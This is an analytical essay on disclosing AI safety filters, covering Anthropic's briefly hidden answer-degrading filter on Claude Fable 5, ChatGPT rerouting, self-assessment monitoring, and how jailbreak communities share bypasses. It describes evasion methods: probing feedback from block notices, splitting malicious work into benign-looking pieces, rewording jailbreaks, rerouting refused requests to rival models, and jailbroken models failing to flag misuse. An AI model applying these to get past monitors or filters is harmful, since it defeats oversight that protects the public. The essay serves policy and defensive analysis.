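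| Situation | Deterred (d) | Bypass (p) | Substitute's harm (g) | Total harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, weak substitute | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.173 |
| Disclosed, no extra deterrence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.212 |
| Disclosed, break-even | 0.263 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.173 |
| Secret, strong substitute | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.430 |
| Disclosed, no extra deterrence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.455 |
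| Disclosed, break-even | 0.149 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.430 |

With the weak substitute, disclosure has to raise deterrence from 10% to about 26% to break even, which means deterring nearly one in five of the people who would otherwise have gone ahead. With the strong substitute, deterrence has to rise to only about 15%, which means deterring roughly one in 18 of those people.

Rewriting the part in square brackets as sg + p(1 − sg) makes the difference easier to see. A blocked user does sg of harm on average, so letting one more person through adds only 1 − sg, which is 0.85 with the weak substitute and 0.55 with the strong one. Deterrence also prevents more harm when the substitute is strong, because each person who gives up would otherwise have done about 0.51 of harm, compared with 0.24 when it is weak. If every blocked user switched to an equally harmful substitute, a bypass would add no harm,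 and any extra deterrence would make disclosure worthwhile. The filter would then also be useless, since blocking a request would prevent no harm.

These figures depend on what counts as deterrence. Someone who reads about the filter and goes straight to another model hasn't given up, even though the company never sees him again. If half of the extra 16% who stay away in the weak-substitute example do this, they add 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 of harm, and the total rises from the break-even level to about 0.198.

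The comparison also changes if people gradually learn how the secret filter works. Suppose probing and word of mouth raise the chance of bypassing it from 5% to 8%, while the chance for the disclosed filter stays at 10%. Disclosure then needs to raise deterrence only to about 17% to break even with the weak substitute. Secrecy therefore looks better in a comparison made at launch than in one made later.

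### What repairs can recover

Disclosure is unlikely to deter one in five attackers when they lose so little from a failed jailbreak. It is more likely to reduce harm by helping outsiders find weaknesses that the company then repairs. Suppose disclosure raises p to 0.10 for a month, repairs then lower it to 0.03 for the rest of the year, and d stays at 0.10. With the weak substitute, total harm is 0.212 per attempt in the first month and 0.158 afterwards. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average is 0.162, compared with 0.173 under secrecy.

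Disclosure reduces harm over the year if the repair is fast enough. H rises linearly with p, so the average p has to be below the secret filter's 0.05. If the repair takes m months, the average is [0.10m + 0.03(12 − m)] ÷ 12, which is below 0.05 when m is less than about 3.4. This limit doesn't depend on how good the substitute is, although a stronger substitute makes both the early loss and the later gain smaller.

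A repair counts as a benefit of disclosure only if the company wouldn't have made it otherwise. If private testers would have found the same weaknesses just as quickly, the only effect of disclosure would have been the added harm in the first month. The benefit also shrinks if attackers adapt to the repair. H doesn't include any extra false positives that the repair causes.

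## Should users be told when a filter has acted?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with new filters in four areas, and users got notice in only three of them. Requests that seemed to involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers to train another model) went to the usual fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users could see the switch. The fourth filter covered work on building frontier AI models. Fable 5 still answered those requests, but Anthropic designed the filter to make the answers worse without any visible sign to the user.

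### The hidden Fable 5 filter

Anthropic disclosed the hidden filter in one passage of a 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the next day, quotes the passage in full. The filter targeted requests for help with tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken the answer by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or applying a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In its launch announcement, the company listed only the other three areas and promised to tell users whenever a request went to Opus 4.8.

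Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source researchers who usually don't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* adds the more practical complaint that researchers had spent money on a model that wasn't doing what they expected.

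Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that, starting that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and developers using the programming interface would get a reason for each refusal. On June 11 it rewrote the passage in the system card to describe only the visible fallback, and recorded the change in the card's changelog. A section on the model's welfare still mentions the old version. It reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, but that the launched version did not increase distress.

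The filter against distillation notified users from the start, but some press reports wrongly describe it as the hidden one. The hidden filter weakened Fable 5's answers, and the arrangement that replaced it switched users to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) wrongly attributes the switch to the hidden version. A researcher can test Opus 4.8 separately because it is a public model, whereas nobody outside Anthropic knew how much worse a weakened Fable 5 answer was.

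### Why Anthropic hid it

In a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and that making them robust takes time. Invisible safeguards can be narrower, it said, and hiding the filter therefore let the company launch sooner, with very few false positives.

The first part of this is sound, because a notice shows an attacker whether each attempt triggered the filter, and automated attacks can use that result to choose the next attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites research in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used this kind of feedback to find universal jailbreaks (which work across a wide range of harmful requests) against Anthropic's classifiers. A company that expects probing therefore needs a wider safety margin, much as the bank in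 the last section moved its threshold to allow for gaming.

Without a notice, an attacker has to judge from the quality of the answers whether the filter has acted. Suppose an ordinary answer to an engineering problem passes a test 80% of the time and one weakened by the filter passes 50% of the time. A single failure proves little. If the attacker collects 16 answers to the same request and assumes the filter is off when at least 11 pass, he will be right about nine times in ten. Hiding the filter slows his search substantially, since each step takes roughly 16 answers instead of one notice, but he can still complete it.

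He also needs to know that 80% is normal. In the essay's comments, one reader thought a Chinese lab would need only a few hours to learn the pattern of weakened answers and would then treat them like refusals. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's best work on AI research may find it hard to recognise anything worse. Both could be right about different tasks. An attacker can time code, but it's much harder to say how good a research suggestion should have been. The filter was aimed at frontier AI development, and anyone seriously engaged in that has the staff and computing power to run such tests.

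The essay also raises an awkward question in a footnote. If hiding a filter makes it harder to beat, why did Anthropic hide this one and not the filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a bypass would seem to matter more? The company's statement suggests that it had built classifiers for those areas that it considered robust enough to be visible, but had not yet done so for AI development. On this reading, Anthropic gave up notifying users to meet a launch date, and the case for silence would have weakened as the classifier improved.

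The claim about false positives is harder to assess. The filter was expected to touch 0.03% of traffic, and at that rate it could wrongly weaken at most 300 requests in a million. That limit is low, but it doesn't show how many of the 300 were mistakes, and it understates the risk for the people most affected. If the 0.1% of organisations where the filter mostly acted sent an average amount of traffic, it would have weakened about 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, the figure would be about 3%.

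### What silence costs an honest user

A researcher asks Fable 5 for help with a training run and gets code that fails. Under the same invented figures, 20% of ordinary answers fail, as do 50% of those the filter has weakened. How likely is it that the filter caused her failure?

| Share of her requests that the filter weakens | Chance that it had weakened an answer that failed |
|---|---|
| 0.03% (the average for all traffic) | less than 0.1% |
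| 3% | 7% |
| 30% | 52% |

An ordinary user can ignore the filter. A researcher in the last row can't tell whether her idea was bad or the filter weakened the answer unless she repeats the work many times or tries another model. She would need the same 16 answers as the attacker, and she probably has less patience for collecting them. With a notice, she would know at once that the filter had acted.

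She also doesn't know which row she is in. The essay's writer talked to many friends in AI safety research, and almost none of them could tell whether their work would set off the filter, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Because they don't know which requests Anthropic weakens, researchers lose a useful tool even for requests that it would have answered properly. Uncertainty was helpful with hidden car trackers, because thieves who didn't know which cars had Lojack were more cautious, which protected every car owner.

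Silence also prevents people from reporting errors. The essay credits user complaints with much of the improvement in Anthropic's earlier filters, and warns that a hidden filter could gradually grow in scope while users blamed the model for getting worse. Anthropic could still have found some errors by reviewing flagged conversations. But its reviewers may not know why someone wanted the help, and they have less reason to look for mistakes when nobody is complaining.

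After the reversal, one of the essay's readers described asking Fable 5 to check some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. He got a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The work was good, and he said he wouldn't have noticed the switch without the message. So even a competent user may be unable to detect a false positive from the answer alone.

The most serious objection concerns competition. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and the company said a filter would also stop those most willing to break the terms. In the original system card, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up AI developers whose models might lack adequate safeguards. After the criticism, a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards also kept foreign adversaries from eroding the American lead in chips and the software that runs them.

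These aims can coexist, but they justify blocking different people. A small American company with good safeguards is a competitor but not a foreign adversary. If its engineers are told when a filter acts, they can compare what Anthropic blocks with the reasons it gives, and publish examples that don't fit. If they get quietly weakened answers instead, an AI developer could restrict its rivals for commercial reasons and describe it as safety. I see no sign in the public record that Anthropic did this, but with a hidden filter, outsiders would have very little evidence either way.

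Telling users that the filter has acted doesn't resolve every complaint about it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction altogether. Both objections apply equally to the visible version, which still blocks the same kind of work.

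Anthropic warned that the visible filter might produce more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Nobody has published how many more there were, or how often attackers bypassed the filter before and after the change. A good comparison might not be possible. The hidden version ran for about two days, and Anthropic withdrew the whole model on June 12 because of US export controls. Anthropic had also made two changes at once, adding the notice and replacing weakened answers with a different model's answers, so either could have caused any difference in bypass rates. The reversal is therefore evidence of how much researchers valued notice, but not of how much security Anthropic lost by providing it.

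### How ChatGPT users learned about rerouting

OpenAI had a similar dispute nine months earlier over a filter with a gentler purpose. On September 2, 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. ChatGPT hadn't disclosed the switch in the conversation.

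After complaints spread, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a safety system that could change the model for a single message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. This is weaker notice than a label on the reply because it reaches only people who already suspect something, and most people don't interrupt a painful conversation to ask which model they are talking to.

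OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed their policies before the complaints began, OpenAI more prominently. Users complained anyway, because they couldn't learn from a general announcement what had happened in their own conversations. Anthropic's hidden filter was meant to make the answer worse, whereas OpenAI's sent people to a model that the company thought would help them more, so a user who never noticed the switch might have lost little except the style she preferred.

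The argument from probing is also weaker for ChatGPT, because OpenAI was usually trying to protect the user, who had no reason to run hundreds of automated tests. Some fans of GPT-4o might have learned to avoid certain words, and a notice would have helped them do it. A better argument for some discretion is that a person in distress may take a warning label badly. But OpenAI could have named the model that wrote the reply without saying what the system had inferred about the user's state of mind.

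### Checking the conversation afterwards

A company can also let the answer through unchanged and review the conversation later. An attacker then gets no signal to help them probe the filter, and an honest researcher gets the model's best answer. The arrangements therefore differ in what happens to the answer as well as in what the user is told.

| Arrangement | Answer | What the user sees at the time |
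|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's visible filters, in the Claude apps | From another model | A notice |
| Fable 5's hidden filter, June 2026 | From Fable 5, weakened | Nothing |
| ChatGPT's rerouting, September 2025 | From another model | The model's name, if she asks |
| Review after the response | Unchanged | Nothing |

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a method of this last kind called self-assessment, in which the model rates its own conversations. According to Zhang and colleagues, each rating also records the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review the conversation, whether the model refused, and a one-sentence explanation. Self-assessment caught 78% of all the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

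*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives more of the results. The check adds less than 2% to the computing required, because the model has already processed the conversation. In a test of four sizes of model, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the model could still recognise those kinds of misuse almost as well. That matters for a hidden monitor, because its operator can't rely on complaints to find out what it is missing.

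When Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The Phoenix report attributes the small drop to feedback, because a blocked attacker can see which message triggered the block and try another version. This result is the closest thing to a measurement of how much it helps attackers to know that a message was blocked, but there was no comparison group of attackers who faced the same detector without feedback.

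The 54% has another possible explanation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that the model judging the conversation is the one the attacker just persuaded to cooperate. A jailbreak that convinced it the request was harmless might also convince it to report no misuse. A separate classifier is usually less intelligent, but it wasn't the one responding to the attacker. O'Shei expects companies to keep both. Anthropic does use self-assessment alongside its other safeguards, and self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that the others missed, so the model evidently isn't fooled every time.

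Harmful conversations are rare, so even at that rate most flags on single conversations would be false alarms. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends its safety team the accounts with several serious ones.

That helps because an account with 100 harmless conversations a day would average one false flag a day, and would get five or more only about one day in 300. If 20 of the 100 were harmful, it would get about 16 flags. This assumes that false flags occur independently, which is optimistic. A security company's conversations all resemble one another, so if the model wrongly flags one, it will probably flag many of the others too.

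The successes that the Phoenix report describes involved large operations. Self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the American centre for missing and exploited children. In September it also found a group using Claude's coding tool to automate romance and investment scams. The customer and the group had both sent requests for long enough to leave a pattern. In such cases, closing an account can still prevent most of the harm.

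Reviewing requests after the model has responded is much less useful against somebody who needs only one dangerous answer, because he already has it when the safety team reads the flag the next morning. This is a strong reason to keep blocking the most dangerous biology requests immediately, even though an attacker learns something from each block. The hidden Fable 5 filter, however, may have been the wrong choice. Building a frontier model takes months and a great many requests, so a pattern across a whole organisation would distinguish a rival lab from a student better than any single question. A lab could avoid this by spreading its work over many accounts, but that would be inconvenient, and under later review honest researchers would have had full answers in the meantime.

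Under self-assessment, a biologist whose conversations the model wrongly flags gets good answers but still doesn't know that a record is building up against her. She can't correct it until Anthropic restricts her account, and then she may not know which conversations were responsible. If Anthropic told her at that point, in enough detail for an appeal, an attacker would learn far less than he would from a message after every request. He would lose an account, and perhaps a day or more, each time he learned something.

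### A public list of what the filter blocks

A notice that a filter has acted comes after a request, but users can read the list of cyber uses beforehand. Anthropic published the list in July 2026 and sorted activities into the four categories mainly by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing malware, sabotaging power or water systems, stealing data | Block |
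| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing existing malware | Allow |

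The top and bottom rows help honest users most. A programmer who gets a fallback while debugging can see from the list that the filter has probably made a mistake, which gives her something specific to report. A penetration tester (someone a company hires to attack its systems) learns that Anthropic knows her work is legitimate and intends to block it anyway, so she can stop rewording her requests and arrange to use something else.

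The middle of the list is less useful. Much of the low-risk category lies in the safety margin, so a user knows only that her request might get through. The rule about finding flaws is even harder to apply. Whether a search is high-risk depends on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. She can't know that about a flaw she hasn't found yet, and the answer will change as other models improve. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change, so an accurate list can go out of date.

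An attacker learns less from Anthropic's document than one might expect. He could already guess that Anthropic doesn't want to help with ransomware, and the visible fallback would have shown him within a minute. The list of benign uses is more useful to him, because it suggests how to disguise a harmful request. But he still doesn't know how the classifier distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones, and a request that stays within benign use is less useful to him. Anthropic also says that fraud, game cheating and getting past anti-bot checks are outside this filter's scope, and that separate classifiers block some of these activities, but it doesn't say which ones.

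The list and the notices are more informative together. An attacker can use the list to choose a promising area and the notices to find out how far he can go in it, so publishing the list makes his probing somewhat more efficient. But I think an honest user gains more from having both than the attacker does. Without the list, she has to guess what was wrong with a request that triggered a notice, and she needs the notices to check that the filters act as described.

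## What do jailbreak communities do with what they learn about filters?

Many people who jailbreak chatbots share the work of probing filters. When one of them finds a prompt that gets past a filter and posts it, others copy or improve it. The effect of disclosing how a filter works therefore depends partly on who belongs to these communities, what they want, and how long a shared jailbreak keeps working.

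### Who tries to get past filters

Trying to get round a refusal is common. Grosse and Ebert's *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 351 remembered a chatbot refusing a task. About two-thirds of that group (231 people, or a quarter of all the users surveyed) had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had deliberately withheld.

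The 231 people the survey counted as jailbreakers were about equally likely to say they wanted to explore the chatbot's limits (129 people), be entertained (121) or get specific information (120), and many gave more than one reason. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Most of them probably wouldn't call themselves jailbreakers, because the survey's definition is broad enough to include someone who rephrased a question once. The figures also don't show how many of the requests were dangerous.

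*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who jailbroke models, conducted in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release. They included professors, an artist, a penetration tester and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Some worried about what the models could do and wanted to show that companies didn't have them under control. Others hoped to be hired or enjoyed the attention, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. None said they wanted to do harm, but the researchers had recruited people who shared their methods openly, which criminals seldom do under their own names.

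Many people in these communities want sexual or romantic fiction. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play with chatbots, reports that Reddit users complained much more often about too little sexual content than about too much, and swapped advice on getting past filters. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues sorted 2,674 prompts that people had shared online as jailbreaks and set aside 1,036 (39%) as role-play stories, often explicit. All of those came from one prompt-sharing site, so the share would probably differ elsewhere. Only about 35% of the 2,674 were universal jailbreaks.

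Researchers read jailbreak forums too. Several researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) began studying attacks on models after seeing users post conversations in which they had bypassed the safeguards.

Some jailbreakers do want to cause harm. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024) documents jailbreaking by the far right. ZeroFox's *Flash Report* describes people on criminal forums discussing alleged jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 within a week of its release, and a Telegram channel offering jailbreaks for older Claude models. ZeroFox sells threat intelligence, and jailbreak sellers may be cheating their customers, so these offers are better evidence of demand than of working jailbreaks.

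Nobody has measured what share of jailbreakers each group makes up. Interviewers reach people who are willing to talk, while security companies look where they expect to find criminals, so their findings can't be combined into one estimate.

### Why motives matter

Publicity can reduce harm while increasing the number of people who try to jailbreak a model. Suppose 1,000 people try in a month, and ten of them intend serious harm. The company then publicises its filter and its account bans. Two of the ten give up, but 200 other people become curious and try. The total rises to 1,198, while the number who intend serious harm falls from ten to eight. A company that looked only at the total would think the publicity had failed.

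Although the 200 newcomers are harmless users themselves, they can still cause harm by sharing jailbreaks. If one of them posts a jailbreak that works, the remaining eight dangerous users don't have to find their own. Suppose this raises each dangerous user's chance of success from 5% to 20%. The expected number of successes is then 8 × 0.20 = 1.6, compared with 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 before the publicity.

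Publicity about penalties will probably affect these people differently. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said that jailbreaking had become a game, and announcing that a filter is very strong may encourage people like him to try to beat it. A clear statement of what the company allows is more useful to someone who wants erotic fiction, because he could then skip the attempt or find a product that permits it. Account bans are a bigger threat to professionals, but few of them intend serious harm.

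### Few people write jailbreaks and many copy them

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early study of shared jailbreaks, is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are obsolete. The study collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and existing datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

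The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which had shared a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts, or 3.5%, kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine each, for a combined total of about 250, or 18% of all the jailbreaks. The most prolific user posted 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

Activity is similarly concentrated in a community that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that the ten most prolific named users on a 4chan board wrote 61 of the 100 posts that drew the most engagement. About 3.7% of those ten users' posts taught others how to make the images, compared with 0.5% of other named users' posts. This community uses image generators and isn't trying to jailbreak a chatbot, but its example suggests that a few teachers can keep a large group going.

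Copying accounts for a substantial share of successful attacks. In the online game that Chen and colleagues studied, where players tried to trick the models guarding one another's accounts, 23.2% of the successful attacks of one main type used text that the attacker had received from someone else. Players evidently devised many of the rest themselves or got them outside the game.

### How long a shared jailbreak lasts

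Most early jailbreaks disappeared quickly. Shen and colleagues grouped 1,405 prompts by similar wording and found 131 families of prompts, which they called "communities". About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families were shared by two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones were shared by 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on jailbreaks that work and abandon the rest, but a prompt might also last longer because more people happened to see it.

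Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and comments on Discord suggest this was because members had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Jailbreakers face a tradeoff over disclosure, since sharing a jailbreak brings them credit but also shows the company what to fix. Jailbreaks from people who wanted to keep using them are therefore probably underrepresented in the public record, compared with those from people who wanted attention.

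Piet and colleagues used votes to track the popularity of jailbreaks. They collected vote counts over time for 76 universal jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of a jailbreak-sharing site, dated February to December 2023. The site didn't record how often people used each jailbreak, so they simulated usage. In their model, a novice picks a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), and an experienced user picks one with probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. Each group makes half of the simulated choices.

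An example with invented votes shows the difference.

| Jailbreak | Net votes | New votes a day | Novices choosing it | Experienced users choosing it | Share of all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old favourite | 600 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| Established | 300 | 5 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| New | 100 | 20 | 10% | 80% | 45% |

The new jailbreak has a tenth of the votes but accounts for 45% of the simulated use. The old favourite stays in use because novices keep finding it at the top of the list.

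In the real voting data, popularity moved slowly from one jailbreak to the next. Piet and colleagues added jailbreaks from other sites and trained a detector on the first month of the combined data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% over the whole period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

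This suggests that a company could keep up with public jailbreaks cheaply, but it is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure because Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector and didn't adapt to it. They also ignored the votes each jailbreak received before its peak day, so their data are more informative about how jailbreaks fade than about how they catch on.

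Most shared jailbreaks now fail against commercial models. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that 42.9% of the jailbreaks in its collection first appeared on Discord. In tests, those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the programming site GitHub. Trying many jailbreaks improves the odds that one will work.

### What members learn from

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed learned mostly by trial and error and from one another. One described trying variations for an hour or two in a kind of trance. Another compared the work to alchemy because people mix things together without knowing why some mixtures work. One company's professional testing team started with a method from academic research, then went back and did what hobbyists on Twitter had been doing for months. But companies published much less about their filters at the time, so the interviews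 can't show how people would use detailed official documents.

In Chen and colleagues' game, some attacks produced a reply that began like a success but didn't count as one under the rules. Players reused these near-misses about as rarely as complete failures, which suggests that they were interested only in attacks that worked. If chatbot users behave similarly, the most valuable information they can get from a forum is which prompts work.

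Refusal messages are another source of information about filters. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 199 people had recognised a refusal because the chatbot showed them its policy. Many of them presumably then tried to get round the refusal, but the survey didn't compare them with people who were refused without an explanation. None of these studies measures how much members learn from leaked system instructions, the hidden text a company uses to tell its chatbot how to behave.

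Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, worry more about academic papers than about forums. Using 2.2 million chatbot conversations, they compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on 12 measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. They found negligible differences in 33 of 36 comparisons. They concluded that ordinary users are limited to fairly simple jailbreaks, and that researchers who publish much more complex attacks could upset a balance that currently favours defenders.

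The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automated tool rated the user's message as toxic. An insult could count as an attempt, while a polite request for a weapon might not. A set of rude messages would naturally resemble ordinary conversation. Shen and colleagues, who relied on users' own labels and checked a sample by hand, found that jailbreaks were on average one and a half times as long as other shared prompts. Creo and colleagues' warning is also still a hypothesis, because they didn't test whether jailbreaks changed after researchers published new attacks.

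No study has isolated the effect of official disclosure on jailbreaking. The closest evidence concerns changes to the filters. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreak prompts were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. This is consistent with jailbreak communities responding to new defences, but each update also changed the model and attracted attention, so the timing doesn't show what they learned from OpenAI's announcements.

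After the November update, about 71% of the jailbreaks that the researchers tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. They inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard without disclosing it. Lightly rewording the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 48% to 86%, so the safeguard was easy to bypass even though it was undisclosed. However, the researchers did the rewording, and forum members might have taken longer to discover that it worked.

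Anthropic's list of permitted and blocked cyber uses, published in July 2026, could provide a better test. A researcher could collect jailbreaks posted before and after publication, test them all on the same model, and check whether jailbreaks for the listed uses improved more than those for other topics. The result would need careful interpretation, because Anthropic introduced a new cyber classifier at about the same time.

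### After Reddit closed a jailbreak forum

On December 18, 2025, Reddit banned ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum that had grown from about 13,500 members in 2023 to more than 229,000. According to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site, members got no warning. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site's normal use. X had announced that its terms would forbid jailbreaking from January 15, 2026, so members who moved there would risk losing their accounts.

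Some of the community moved at once. PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling Discord servers, but gave no numbers. On December 20, somebody registered a new website under the forum's name. URLert, an automated website-profiling service, describes it as a discussion site for jailbreaks of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and ranks it about 1.8 millionth by traffic. The site is evidence that displacement began within two days, but its low rank suggests that most of the 229,000 members didn't go there. They may have joined Discord, found another forum or lost interest, and nobody has published figures that would show which.

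Studies of other banned communities suggest that many members lost interest. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) examined Reddit's 2015 ban of two hateful forums, using more than 100 million posts and comments. More members than expected left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to didn't become more hateful. The study covered only Reddit, so it couldn't show whether people who left kept posting hate speech on other sites.

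*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) follows two communities that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against their forums. One forum was for supporters of Donald Trump and the other for "incels" (men who resent their lack of sexual partners). Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but signs of hostility and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters. A ban can therefore shrink a community while its remaining members become more extreme.

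For jailbreakers, the equivalent of rising extremism might be a larger share of skilled members. Suppose a forum has 50 devoted members who each write ten jailbreaks a month, and 950 casual ones who each write one every five months. Together they write 500 + 190 = 690 a month. If all the devoted members move to a new site but only a tenth of the casual ones do, the community shrinks by about 85%, from 1,000 people to 145, but its output falls by only about 25%, to 519 jailbreaks a month.

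A forum's size may also matter less for jailbreaks than for hate speech. A hateful post does more harm when more people see it, whereas a jailbreak that only a few people have read can do harm if one of them is a criminal. But a smaller forum attracts fewer newcomers, so fewer people go on to become its next experts.

Closing one forum may have less effect now because jailbreakers use several platforms for different purposes. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes a report by Open Measures, which monitors fringe websites. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the report, says people discover jailbreaking methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, sell them on Telegram and use X mainly for promotion. He calls his view of X a subjective interpretation, and the article gives no figures for any platform. If this division is roughly right, Reddit's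 ban removed a place where newcomers could find jailbreaks but left the places where people develop and sell them.

The ban may also have made it harder for companies to see what jailbreakers are doing. Inie and colleagues report that AI developers used the public collections that a few enthusiasts kept. Anyone could read the Reddit forum, including the people who repair filters, but many Discord servers require an invitation. Companies can still learn from formal reports, but people who jailbreak for entertainment have less reason to file them than to show their friends what they found.

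Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users have begun learning to make their own sexual deepfakes in private as the legal risks of sharing them have grown. Fewer shared images would mean less humiliation for the victims, but counting public posts would overestimate how much the problem had shrunk.

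## Where does misuse go when one AI system blocks it?

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for experiments that could have made a virus more dangerous. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report from that September, traces the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developers knew refusals bothered these customers, so they built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then used a test that failed if any such request still reached Claude.

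Few cases of displacement are this clear, because the developers wrote the rerouting specifically to avoid refusals. They wrote it once, and dozens of scientists could then switch models without effort. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and similar research can lead to vaccines. A filter classified these requests as too risky, but nobody knows how much harm they led to on other models.

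### Moves that followed a block

Misuse can also move to a weaker model from the same company. Anthropic found a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says that its classifiers had confined the work to those models and that the models gave mainly clerical help. This is Anthropic's own estimate of its safeguards, and it doesn't cover any help the researcher got from other companies.

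Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, to train its own models, but gave up after the filters spoiled the results. Its employees switched to another American company's best model and to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that Anthropic still sold, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had no safeguard that blocked cyber requests.

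Other users stay with the same model and disguise what they want. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons also hid its purpose and spread its work over many sessions.

A blocked user may also settle for something less harmful. A Russian operator running a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Criminologists would call this a change of offence, and it probably reduced the harm.

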